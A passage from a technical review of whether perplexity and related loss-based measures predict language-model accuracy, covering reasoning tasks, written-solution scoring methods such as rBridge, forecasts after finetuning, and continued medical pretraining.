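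The direct route also works on tests with no obvious loss to measure. In coding tests, for example, a program can be correct without resembling the reference answer, and Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores on two such tests to within 2 points. Like the ladder, though, their method gains little from models that only guess, and they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. They also acknowledge that an intermediate loss can make a forecast easier to interpret.

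The choice between the two routes matters mainly to developers planning their next model, because both require a series of training runs on the same text. Someone choosing between finished models from different companies does not have such a series. They can still measure answer loss on any model that makes its token probabilities available, but the fitted curves do not apply, because every curve here comes from models that share a design and a training corpus.

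## Does it still work when answering takes a chain of reasoning?

Perplexity can still predict accuracy on questions that take several steps, but only if the scored text includes those steps. Loss on a written solution works well for comparing checkpoints of one training run and for using small models to choose between corpora. It works poorly for ranking finished reasoning models from different developers. Other statistics from the same predictions rank those models much better, but only after the statistics are combined using known test scores.

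### A word problem, with and without its working

Suppose a question reads: "A clinic has 17 boxes of 24 masks and uses 139 masks. How many are left?" The working is "17 × 24 = 408, 408 − 139 = 269". Two models might assign these probabilities, with each number counted as one token:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "269" straight after the question | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "408" after "17 × 24 =" | 0.95 | 0.60 |
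| "269" after "408 − 139 =" | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity of the bare answer | 50 | 10 |
| Perplexity over the two results in the working | 1.05 | 1.54 |
| Chance of getting both steps right | 90% | 42% |

The second model has a far lower answer perplexity but solves the problem less than half as often. Scoring only the final answer tests whether a model can do both calculations at once, which is unnecessary if it can write them down.

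Real models show a similar gap. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without written reasoning in 29 open-weight models. To prevent reasoning, they wrote the opening of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics questions that the models tended to answer at length, these forced answers were right 17.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% when the models reasoned first. Asking for only the answer did not prevent reasoning. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, still wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the mathematics questions with its reasoning mode off. An ordinary zero-shot score may therefore include the effect of reasoning that a bare-answer score leaves out.

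The bare answer still gives some information about accuracy with reasoning. Across the 29 models, each additional point of forced accuracy on the mathematics questions went with about one more point of gain from reasoning, and therefore about two more points of accuracy with reasoning. Models that differ widely in ability will probably keep their order, since the reversal in the table is more likely between models that are close.

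A second difficulty is that many workings are correct. The chance of a right answer is a sum over all of them:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(working | question) × p(answer | question, working)

A model's probability of answering correctly is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that reach the right answer, and a written solution supplies only one term of that sum. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 directly one time in ten, and otherwise adds 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. Even if it always gets the right answer, it gives the direct solution a probability of at most 0.1, which adds 3.3 bits to the loss. Most of that penalty falls on the first few tokens, where the two methods diverge, because the model can predict the rest well once it has seen them. Over a solution of 100 tokens, the penalty averages only 0.033 bits per token.

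*LUMOS* (2026) avoids this problem by letting each model write its own reasoning and then scoring the correct answer after it. The score no longer depends on someone else's method, but generating the reasoning takes most of the compute that running the test itself would take.

### Scoring a written solution

The alternative is to supply a worked solution and measure how well each model predicts it, given the question. This is answer perplexity with a much longer answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried it with the solutions that come with GSM8K and MATH. They used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted this curve:

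−log(pass rate) = ξ + K × (−log G)^κ

G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are constants. The pass rate is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts is right. On GSM8K the constants hardly changed when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. For a formula based on training compute, the constants were stable only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 100 of the target's compute. The two formulas gave about equally accurate forecasts, though, and on MATH the exponent κ was stable over a much shorter range.

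Schaeffer and colleagues find it puzzling that the likelihood of one reference solution tracks success when many other solutions are valid. Part of the reason may be that all the models come from one family and were trained on the same text. They probably assign similar relative probabilities to the different solution methods, so the probabilities of all correct solutions rise together. Those relative probabilities may differ between models from different developers.

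### rBridge: solutions written by a stronger model

The solutions supplied with a test are not always good text to score. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's loss was on average 74.7% lower on reasoning written by GPT-4o than on the tests' own answers, across five tests. They argue that small models give a clearer signal on text that resembles their training data. Stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which an earlier method left in its solutions, made the predictions worse.

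Their method, rBridge, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes step-by-step reasoning for each question, and the final answer is dropped.
2. The small model processes the question and the reasoning, which gives a loss for each token of the reasoning.
3. Each loss is multiplied by a weight, which is the probability GPT-4o gave that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. The average of these weighted losses is the score.

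The weights are meant to favour the steps that matter. GPT-4o would assign a probability close to 1 to "408" after "17 × 24 =", but a much lower one to "First" or "So" as the opening word, so an error on the number counts more.

Koh and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from two training runs, with 1 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted curves from the small model's score to the large model's accuracy after the same amount of training. The table gives the average error on held-out checkpoints, in percentage points:

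| Test | Small model's accuracy | Loss on the test's own answer | Loss on GPT-4o's reasoning | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| MATH (500 questions) | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.3 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 1.6 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

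Nearly all the improvement comes from scoring written reasoning. The weights add very little, so plain perplexity on a good solution would have done almost as well. The gain is largest on ARC, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, where the test's own answer is only a multiple-choice option. The prompt may exaggerate this gain, because its five worked examples showed reasoning, which makes a bare option an unlikely continuation.

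A harder test than comparing checkpoints reused the fitted curves to predict the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a second corpus. The errors were at most 1.4 points on four tests but 9.7 on CommonsenseQA. On the 25 corpora of Magnusson and colleagues, rBridge scores from models with fewer than 100 million parameters put 80.8% of pairs of corpora in the right order. The target was accuracy on ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the harder reasoning tests were too noisy at that scale.

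### Beyond loss: eighty statistics of the same predictions

Patel and colleagues also score written solutions, but they replace loss with a library of other measures. They call the solutions "expert-written", though language models wrote all of them in the experiments. Three open-weight reasoning models (Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B) wrote the solutions for the hard tests, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote those for the easier ones. The researchers kept solutions with wrong answers. They used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using all of it.

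At each token, the library records ten statistics, such as the loss, the rank of the actual token among the model's predictions, and how evenly the model spreads its probability. It averages each of them with eight kinds of weight, which gives 80 measures. One of the most successful is frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy:

score = Σ frequency(token) × hit(token) / Σ frequency(token)

A hit is 1 if the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable tokens, and 0 otherwise. Frequency is how common the token is in the whole collection of solutions. The score for a test is the average over its questions. For example, with invented frequencies:

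| Token | Frequency | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.1% | 1 |
| × | 2% | 1 |
| 24 | 0.1% | 1 |
| = | 4% | 1 |
| 408 | 0.01% | 0 |

The model gets four of five tokens right, or 80%, but its weighted score is 6.2/6.21, or 99.8%, so the one mistake that would ruin the answer barely lowers the score. This measure mainly reflects how well a model follows the common words and symbols of a solution, which very small models can already do to different degrees.

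Patel and colleagues' measures need only the text of the solution and the predictions of the model under test. rBridge also needs the probabilities that the solution's writer gave to each token, which do not exist for a human writer and are unavailable for many commercial models. Unlike rBridge, their measures can therefore use a textbook's worked examples or a specialist's notes, although Patel and colleagues did not test human solutions.

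### Three tests of the measures

The first test was the ranking of 18 reasoning models in which web-text loss did poorly. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and could write up to 28,000 tokens per question, and the six benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average Spearman correlations with accuracy were:

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
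| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The 0.81 correlation calls for some caution. Patel and colleagues learned the combination from the real accuracies of 60% of the models on four of the tests, then ranked all 18 models on the other two. When they learned it from only one test, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70. The best single measure was also chosen using known accuracies. The comparison leaves out the rule of picking the larger model, which did well among older base models.

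Plain perplexity predicted accuracy poorly on MMLU-Pro. Unweighted loss on the written solutions had a correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy (with the sign reversed), compared with 0.52 for general web text, even though the solutions are much closer to the task. The models had gone through six different kinds of later training, which can change their confidence and style of reasoning without a matching change in accuracy. That probably explains why loss on written solutions predicts accuracy among models trained with the same recipe but not here. rBridge was designed for models that share a recipe, so its low score here does not contradict its earlier results.

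It is less clear why the better measures work. The most frequently chosen single measure was top-1 accuracy weighted by 1 − frequency, which Patel and colleagues interpret as agreement on rare, informative tokens. But if frequency means a token's share of all tokens, these weights are nearly equal. In the example above, they range from 0.96 to 0.9999 and give a score of 79.8%, almost the same as without weighting. The gain over loss may come mostly from counting hits, because a hit counts the same however confident the model was. In the best combination of three measures, higher frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy even lowers a model's combined score.

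That same measure did best in the second test, which used the 25 corpora again. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target models' computation, it put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order. Matching it with small models' own test accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much computation. It also beat rBridge at almost every amount of computation, although the comparison used a reproduction of rBridge with Llama-3.3-70B in place of GPT-4o. The measure was chosen from 80 candidates after the results were in, so its performance is somewhat overstated. The target was average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests that need little reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about hard problems.

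In the third test, Patel and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through training. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to fit curves that predict accuracy from each measure, then used the curves to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The new measures had an average error of 2.4 points over the same ten tests, compared with 5.9 for web-text loss and 5.5 for compute. They were the most accurate on five of the ten, but missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA. For the hard reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the measures themselves, not accuracy, with an average error of about 3% of each measure's range.

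### Whose solution, and in what style?

A score on a written solution partly reflects how closely a model's style matches the writer's. Nine of the 18 reasoning models belong to or derive from the Qwen3 family, as does one of the three solution writers, so the scores may favour those nine models. Averaging over several writers should reduce this effect. Koh and colleagues saw no meaningful difference when Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o, but they were scoring small base models, which have no trained reasoning style.

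Top-5 accuracy also depends on the tokenizer. It counts tokens, and a tokenizer that splits words into more pieces creates more tokens that are easy to predict, such as the end of a long drug name. Unlike bits per byte, top-5 accuracy has no simple correction for this.

A field also needs good worked solutions to score. For the tests in rBridge, GPT-4o wrote them for less than $10 per test, and removing the wrong ones made little difference in early trials. This suggests that filtering matters little for school mathematics, where most of the solutions were presumably right. In a speciality where strong models often make mistakes, a model could score well by predicting the same mistakes, and Patel and colleagues leave open how quickly the measures degrade with weaker solutions. Scoring existing solutions takes less than five minutes per test, compared with about two hours to generate answers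 to 100 problems once.

### Short factual questions

Many questions in medicine or law require only one fact, such as a drug's name or the length of a time limit, and no calculation. Reasoning can add little to such answers when the prompt contains the information. On HotpotQA, where models had to combine facts from supplied Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain from reasoning of only 0.7 points. Base models answer directly, so the bare answer is the natural text to score.

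Reasoning can help a model recall facts from memory. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), it improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, counting only facts that the model had evidently stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes that reasoning helps because the extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever they contain, and because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports gains of only 1.1 to 1.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of general-knowledge questions, but those came from adding "think step by step" to the prompt of a model that already reasoned.

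Specialised fields contain many rare facts, so the bare answer's probability may understate what a reasoning model can recall. A full expert solution is unlikely to help much, because recalling a fact involves few steps. Putting a sentence or two of related facts before the answer might help, but none of these studies tested whether that ranks models better.

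## Does perplexity before finetuning predict accuracy after it?

Perplexity before finetuning is a good predictor of accuracy after it among base models that differ widely in size and amount of training. It can fail completely among models of the same size, and in one experiment with 50 models, those with lower perplexity usually did worse after finetuning. Nearly all of this evidence is about text perplexity. Only *TuneAhead* measured pair perplexity, and it compared datasets for one model instead of comparing models.

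### Finetuning every model for every test

The most favourable evidence comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, zero-shot on 24 benchmarks. They then finetuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples, and tested it again. The finetuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

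To measure perplexity, they collected Wikipedia articles, questions from the StackExchange forums (without the answers) and abstracts of papers on arXiv. All of the text dates from 2025, after every model was released, so none of the models could have trained on it. They measured the loss in bits per byte, ranked the models by it and compared this ranking with the ranking on each benchmark.

The table gives Kendall's tau, with the equivalent pairwise accuracy in brackets. The figures for the two medical benchmarks, MedMCQA and HeadQA (drawn from Spanish exams for healthcare specialists), are averages over the three kinds of text.

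| What is compared | All 24 benchmarks | MedMCQA | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and accuracy, both before finetuning | 0.48 (74%) | 0.58 (79%) | 0.68 (84%) |
| Perplexity and accuracy, both after finetuning | 0.74 (87%) | 0.74 (87%) | 0.82 (91%) |
| Perplexity before, accuracy after: base models | 0.78 (89%) | 0.79 (90%) | 0.86 (93%) |
| Perplexity before, accuracy after: instruction-tuned models | 0.51 (76%) | 0.64 (82%) | 0.62 (81%) |

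For the second row, Zhang and colleagues also trained each model on part of the Wikipedia, StackExchange or arXiv text before measuring its perplexity on the rest, so the result is not a forecast. The last two rows show whether perplexity can predict accuracy in practice, because they use a measurement that anyone can take before finetuning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the first row to some developers including much more test-like material in training than others. This raises zero-shot scores without a matching improvement in text prediction. Finetuning every model in the same way removes much of that advantage, as format annealing was meant to do for code models. Worked examples in the prompt have a similar but weaker effect. The average tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 zero-shot, 0.61 with five examples and 0.76 after finetuning.

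The medical results are at least as good as the average, although none of the scored text was specifically medical. This is probably because models that differ this much in size are easy to rank on most subjects. The choice of text still mattered somewhat. For base models, StackExchange questions best predicted both mathematics benchmarks and MedMCQA (0.87, against 0.78 for Wikipedia and 0.72 for the abstracts). Wikipedia text best predicted Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia.

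Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with finetuning, including a third medical benchmark, MedQA. Most of the models that failed to improve were small. The figures therefore cover only benchmarks on which finetuning improved most models, and they might not apply to a new medical benchmark.

They also had to drop all eight Gemma models from the perplexity comparisons. These models need a special marker at the start of every input, and the testing library left it out when splitting long documents. Gemma 7B therefore scored worse on Wikipedia (4.78 bits per byte) than Pythia-410M (1.07), a far weaker model. A smaller error of this kind could change a ranking without being noticed.

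### Why instruction tuning weakens the forecast

According to Zhang and colleagues, instruction tuning tends to raise both benchmark scores and perplexity on general text. Developers tune their models in different ways and to different degrees, so perplexity may rise more for some models than for others, which can change their ranking by perplexity.

Suppose one base model scores 0.70 bits per byte and another scores 0.72. Heavy instruction tuning raises the first to 0.76, and light tuning raises the second to 0.73. The first model now looks worse, even if it would still be more accurate after finetuning. The change in perplexity comes from the developer's tuning, and much of it is unrelated to medicine, law or any other subject.

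The gap between 0.78 and 0.51 probably overstates this effect, because the two groups also differ in size. Without Gemma, there are 33 base models and 20 instruction-tuned ones. Twelve of the base models are GPT-2 or Pythia models, which have no instruction-tuned versions in the comparison. Five of these have fewer than 500 million parameters, while the smallest instruction-tuned models have about 500 million. The base models are therefore more spread out and easier to rank. A fairer test would include only base models that have an instruction-tuned version, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

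The kind of text also made more difference for instruction-tuned models. Tau averaged about 0.56 over the 24 benchmarks for both Wikipedia and the abstracts, but only 0.40 for StackExchange questions. For base models, StackExchange did about as well as Wikipedia (0.80 and 0.81). One possible reason is that instruction tuning usually trains a model to write answers, not to predict what a user will ask. If so, pair perplexity would be a poor choice for instruction-tuned models, because it scores the question as well as the answer. No study here tested this.

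After finetuning, most instruction-tuned models ranked close to their base versions overall. So when a developer publishes both, the base version's perplexity is probably the better guide to how either will do after finetuning.

### Fifty models of one size

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared models of the same size. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the mixture of text, and the filtering and labelling of documents. They then finetuned all 50 models on three kinds of task: commonsense questions, questions with a retrieved document to consult, and questions to answer from memory.

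They tried to predict which model in each of the 1,225 pairs would do better after finetuning, using five proxies:

- **Ordinary perplexity** is text perplexity on the Pile, a large mixed collection of web pages, papers, books, code and other writing.
- **Span-corruption perplexity** uses the same collection but hides about 15% of the tokens, in stretches of three on average, and scores only the hidden ones. For example, a model might see "Myocardial infarction, commonly called a ___, occurs when part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply" and have to fill in "heart attack". Unlike in ordinary prediction, it can use the words after the gap.
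- **Three few-shot scores** measure accuracy on the three kinds of task before finetuning, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. These need labelled questions, which the perplexities do not.

The table shows the share of pairs that each proxy put in the right order:

| Proxy | Commonsense | With a retrieved document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
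| Span-corruption perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot, with a retrieved document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier using all five | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity predicted finetuned accuracy worse than chance on all three tasks. Few-shot accuracy was not a dependable replacement, because it predicted well only when the model was given a retrieved document. Few-shot accuracy on questions answered from memory did not predict finetuned accuracy even on the same kind of question. The version with a document may have worked because it depends more on following the examples and using the context, which finetuning can build on, but Zeng and colleagues did not test why it worked.

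The classifier in the last row learned from the finetuned results of 60% of the models and predicted the order of the rest. It used ordinary perplexity, apparently by learning to treat a high value as a sign of better finetuned performance. That rule works for these 50 models, but there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

Chance cannot explain the poor result for ordinary perplexity. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs of models by how far apart their performance was after finetuning. The few-shot score with a retrieved document predicted the better model about half the time for the closest pairs and about 90% of the time for the furthest apart. Ordinary perplexity became less accurate as the gap grew, which is when choosing the right model matters most.

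### Why the two studies disagree

A pairwise accuracy of 33% is equivalent to a tau of −0.34 on the scale Zhang and colleagues used. The other two tasks have taus of −0.24 and −0.29. The base models in the earlier comparison had a tau of +0.78, so the studies' results differ in the direction of the relationship as well as its strength.

Model size and amount of training explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' largest model has 200 times as many parameters as their smallest, whereas Zeng and colleagues' 50 models are the same size and had the same amount of extra training. When Zhang and colleagues compared benchmark rankings within groups of similar-sized models, the average tau between finetuned benchmarks fell from 0.76 to between 0.28 and 0.70. The average was 0.30 among the Yi models, which used similar amounts of computation.

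They did not repeat this test with perplexity. But if one finetuned benchmark predicts another poorly among models of the same size, perplexity on general text is unlikely to do much better. The data therefore support the view that much of the 0.78 comes from differences in size and computation. Removing those differences should bring tau closer to zero, but cannot by itself make it negative.

Differences in training objective are a likely cause of the reversal. Some of the 50 models were trained to fill gaps instead of predicting the next token, so ordinary perplexity measures them on a task they were trained on less. A model trained only on filling gaps, at the highest learning rate, had a perplexity of 3.27 and scored 75.3 on commonsense questions after finetuning. The corresponding next-token model had a perplexity of 2.58 and scored 70.9.

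Zeng and colleagues published the figures for every model, so we can check this explanation by counting pairs of models that differ in only one respect. The counts below use the finetuned commonsense scores and exclude ties. They also exclude the five models with filtered or labelled documents, because the published figures for two of them duplicate those of two others.

| What differs within a pair | Ordinary perplexity | Span-corruption perplexity |
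|---|---|---|
| Only the learning rate | 8 of 64 (13%) | 43 of 62 (69%) |
| Only the training objective | 27 of 103 (26%) | 80 of 105 (76%) |
| Only the mixture of training text | 10 of 28 (36%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

Different training objectives contribute to the reversal, but it also occurs without them. Ordinary perplexity did worst on pairs of models with the same objective and different learning rates. Even among the ten models in the count trained purely on next-token prediction, it ordered only 10 of 41 pairs correctly. This matters because most base models that people download were trained that way.

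**The learning rate** has the clearest support as a cause. Higher rates mostly led to higher perplexity and better finetuned results. For example, in models trained to continue a given opening, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased perplexity from 2.54 to 2.62 and the finetuned commonsense score from 70.0 to 73.5. The consistent direction is more informative than the exact percentages, because the pairs overlap and all come from one starting model.

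It is unclear why the learning rate has this effect. If the rate was still high when training ended, the weights may not have fully settled, which would raise perplexity but could be quickly corrected by finetuning with smaller steps. A high rate may also leave a model in a state that finetuning disrupts less. Zeng and colleagues tested neither possibility.

**The scored text** may also explain some of perplexity's wrong predictions. One of the six text mixtures contained web pages, code, books, papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange, much like the Pile. The other five all left out papers and StackExchange, and four left out other sources too. Models trained on the broad mixture had the lowest perplexity on the Pile but lost nine of ten comparisons with models trained on the narrower ones. In the remaining comparisons between mixtures, ordinary perplexity was right 9 times out of 18. Low perplexity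 on the Pile may therefore partly reflect training on the same kinds of text, which is of little use for commonsense questions.

The Pile includes some medical and legal text, but Zeng and colleagues did not report perplexity on that text separately. They also did not measure perplexity on the tasks' own questions and answers. Perplexity on the answers might have predicted finetuned accuracy better. But a higher learning rate could also raise answer perplexity while improving finetuned accuracy, so measuring perplexity on text from the task would not necessarily remove the reversal.

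The two studies are compatible if perplexity mainly reflects a model's size and amount of training. Perplexity and finetuned accuracy improve together as either increases. Among models with the same size and amount of training, differences come from the training recipe, which can improve one measure while worsening the other.

### When the choice of model hardly matters

Perplexity can also fail to predict finetuned accuracy because the models score nearly the same after finetuning. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* compared 27 models with only 16 million parameters each. Most came from federated training, in which many data holders train a shared model without pooling their data. Perplexity on held-out text from the pretraining sources ranged from 89 to 384, but after full finetuning the models scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Five models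 finetuned the same way from random weights, without pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6.

Pretraining therefore made almost no difference to the finetuned scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was −0.28, which is in the expected direction but weak. When the researchers trained only the final layer, the correlation was stronger, at 0.42. They count this as the closest agreement among their finetuned tests, but models with higher perplexity tended to score higher, which is the opposite of the expected direction.

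The study also measured perplexity on the text of the GLUE tasks, without their answers. This correlated closely with perplexity on the pretraining sources (Spearman 0.93) but was not much better at predicting finetuned scores. In the published figures for 24 of the models, the model with lower perplexity on the GLUE text had the higher finetuned score in 155 of 263 pairs (59%). The model with by far the lowest perplexity scored 51.9, and 18 of the other 23 scored higher.

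We can't conclude much about current models from ones this small. A 7-billion-parameter model with random weights would not match a pretrained one after a little finetuning on medical questions. But a milder form of the same problem could arise when the finetuning set is large and the task is simple, such as sorting documents into categories. The differences between candidate models after finetuning may then be too small for any earlier measurement to predict.

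### When longer pretraining makes the finetuned model worse

Longer pretraining normally lowers perplexity, so perplexity should easily predict finetuned performance across checkpoints from one training run. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found an exception. They finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a set of conversations called Anthropic-HH.

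Before finetuning, the model kept improving on every test as pretraining continued. After finetuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on standard question-answering and reasoning tests, roughly matching a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Choosing the checkpoint with the best zero-shot results would therefore have produced a worse finetuned model.

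The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of pretraining. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The result depends on two quantities that move in opposite directions:

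perplexity after finetuning = perplexity before finetuning + damage from finetuning

Suppose extra pretraining lowers a model's perplexity on web text from 20 to 19, but finetuning then raises it by 3 instead of 1. Perplexity after finetuning is then 22 instead of 21. When finetuning changed the weights only slightly, it raised perplexity little, and longer pretraining still helped. When it changed them more, perplexity after finetuning first fell and then rose as pretraining continued, both on web text and on held-out examples of the finetuning task.

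The controlled experiments show that the effect can occur without differences in the final learning rate, but they used tiny models and measured perplexity after finetuning, not accuracy. OLMo-1B got worse at question answering after finetuning on conversations, which can erode knowledge that the conversations don't use. Finetuning on the questions themselves might do less harm.

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the damage outweighs the gain. Llama 3 8B, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, falls in between at about 1,900. One could reasonably suspect the effect in small models with very long pretraining, but the evidence does not establish where it begins.

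Greater sensitivity to finetuning might also explain part of Zeng and colleagues' result. A model trained at a low learning rate could have low perplexity and still lose more when finetuning changes its weights. This is conjecture, because their experiments did not measure sensitivity.

### Pair perplexity as one signal among many

*TuneAhead* forecasts the result of finetuning from pair perplexity on the finetuning dataset and 23 other features. The main experiment used more than 1,300 finetuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with accuracy on MMLU as the outcome to predict. The runs differed in their finetuning settings and in the size, subject and quality of their datasets, some of which had errors added on purpose.

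| Information used | Typical error (points) | Correlation between forecast and result | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair perplexity alone | 6.58 | 0.92 | 33% |
| 14 features of the dataset, including perplexity | 3.50 | 0.99 | 49% |
| 10 features of a short trial run | 3.38 | 0.99 | 56% |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 0.99 | 95% |

The correlation was 0.92, but two-thirds of the forecasts based on perplexity alone were off by more than 3 points. The correlation could be high despite these errors because the final scores varied widely. The published error and R² imply a standard deviation of about 17 points, and some runs ended far below the original model. Perplexity helped to separate very bad datasets from good ones but was too imprecise to choose between two good ones. On Llama 3 8B, with fewer runs to fit, the typical error rose to 10 points.

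The trial run was the first 100 steps of finetuning, during which the researchers recorded how the loss and the weights changed. The most influential features were how steady the loss was and how little it changed when they slightly altered the weights. Among the features of the data, near-duplicate examples and examples unlike the rest were the strongest signs of a poor result. Perplexity on the finetuning pairs cannot reliably reveal either problem, since a repeated example can be as predictable as a unique one.

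Comparisons between models that use perplexity before finetuning share a weakness, because perplexity measures a model's current predictions, while accuracy after finetuning depends partly on how the model responds to new training. The short trial run measures some of that response directly. *TuneAhead* tested this only across datasets and settings with one model at a time, and nobody has yet shown that 100 steps of finetuning would correctly rank models like the 50 that Zeng and colleagues trained.

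## Does further training that lowers a field's perplexity raise accuracy?

Continued pretraining on a field's text usually lowers perplexity on that text, but accuracy on the field's questions may rise, stay flat or fall. The clearest gains came when the model had previously seen little text in the language of the questions. In English-language medicine, lower perplexity often brought little or no improvement in accuracy before finetuning. Perplexity was a good predictor of how base models would rank after finetuning, largely because the models differed in size. It loses that advantage here because each comparison is between versions of one model, which are the same size.

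### Learning a field's style and learning its facts

A medical corpus can teach a model the field's vocabulary and style, for instance that "infarction" often follows "myocardial" and that treatment advice often begins "patients should receive". It can also teach facts, such as which drug treats which disease. Both kinds of learning lower perplexity, but most passages contain far more routine wording than tokens that depend on a particular fact. Suppose that only 5 of every 100 tokens depend on facts:

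| | Loss on wording (nats) | Loss on facts (nats) | Average loss | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.15 | 23.3 |
| After learning only the wording | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| After learning only the facts | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.90 | 18.2 |

Learning only the wording lowers perplexity by 43%. Learning only the facts lowers it by 22%, even though the typical probability of a factual token rises from 0.25% to 37%.

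Answer perplexity can also fall because a model learns the style of a field's text. A model that learns that a drug name usually follows "patients should receive" might raise the probability of the right drug from 1% to 5% and that of a wrong one from 2% to 10%. If each name is one token, the answer perplexity falls from 100 to 20, but the model still gives the wrong drug twice the probability of the right one.

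A model can predict the sentences that state a fact almost perfectly and still answer questions about that fact incorrectly. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until its perplexity on them was about 1. The model's accuracy on questions about the articles rose from 9.5% to only 27.6%, while the original model scored 72.2% when it had the relevant article in its prompt.

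In one of the paper's examples, the article on *Oppenheimer* states that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without naming the film in that sentence. A model that has memorised the article can predict the name from the words just before it, but a question about the film's editor doesn't supply those words. This may explain why lower perplexity on an article doesn't always lead to more accurate answers about it.

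Accuracy rose steadily as perplexity approached 1, so perplexity was informative for much of the training. But among runs that had all reached 1, those with more passes through the articles or moderately higher learning rates were typically more accurate, and perplexity could not distinguish them. Accuracy also depended on the order of training. It was 30.3% after training on the articles and then on question-answer pairs about other films, and 48.1% with the best method that began with question-answer pairs. These perplexities were measured on the training articles, so they reflect memorisation, and perplexity on held-out text might behave differently.

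### MedLLM: half the perplexity, the same accuracy

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, found almost no link between perplexity and accuracy in a very small model. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on general text, then continued on web passages that resembled medical exam questions. Perplexity on held-out passages from this second corpus fell from 27.3 after 1,000 steps to 15.7 after 8,000 and 13.6 after 25,000. Few-shot accuracy hardly changed:

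| Steps of medical training | MMLU, medical subjects | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3% | 33.8% | 26.5% | 29.9% |
| 2,000 | 27.7% | 33.8% | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| 8,000 | 29.2% | 33.5% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
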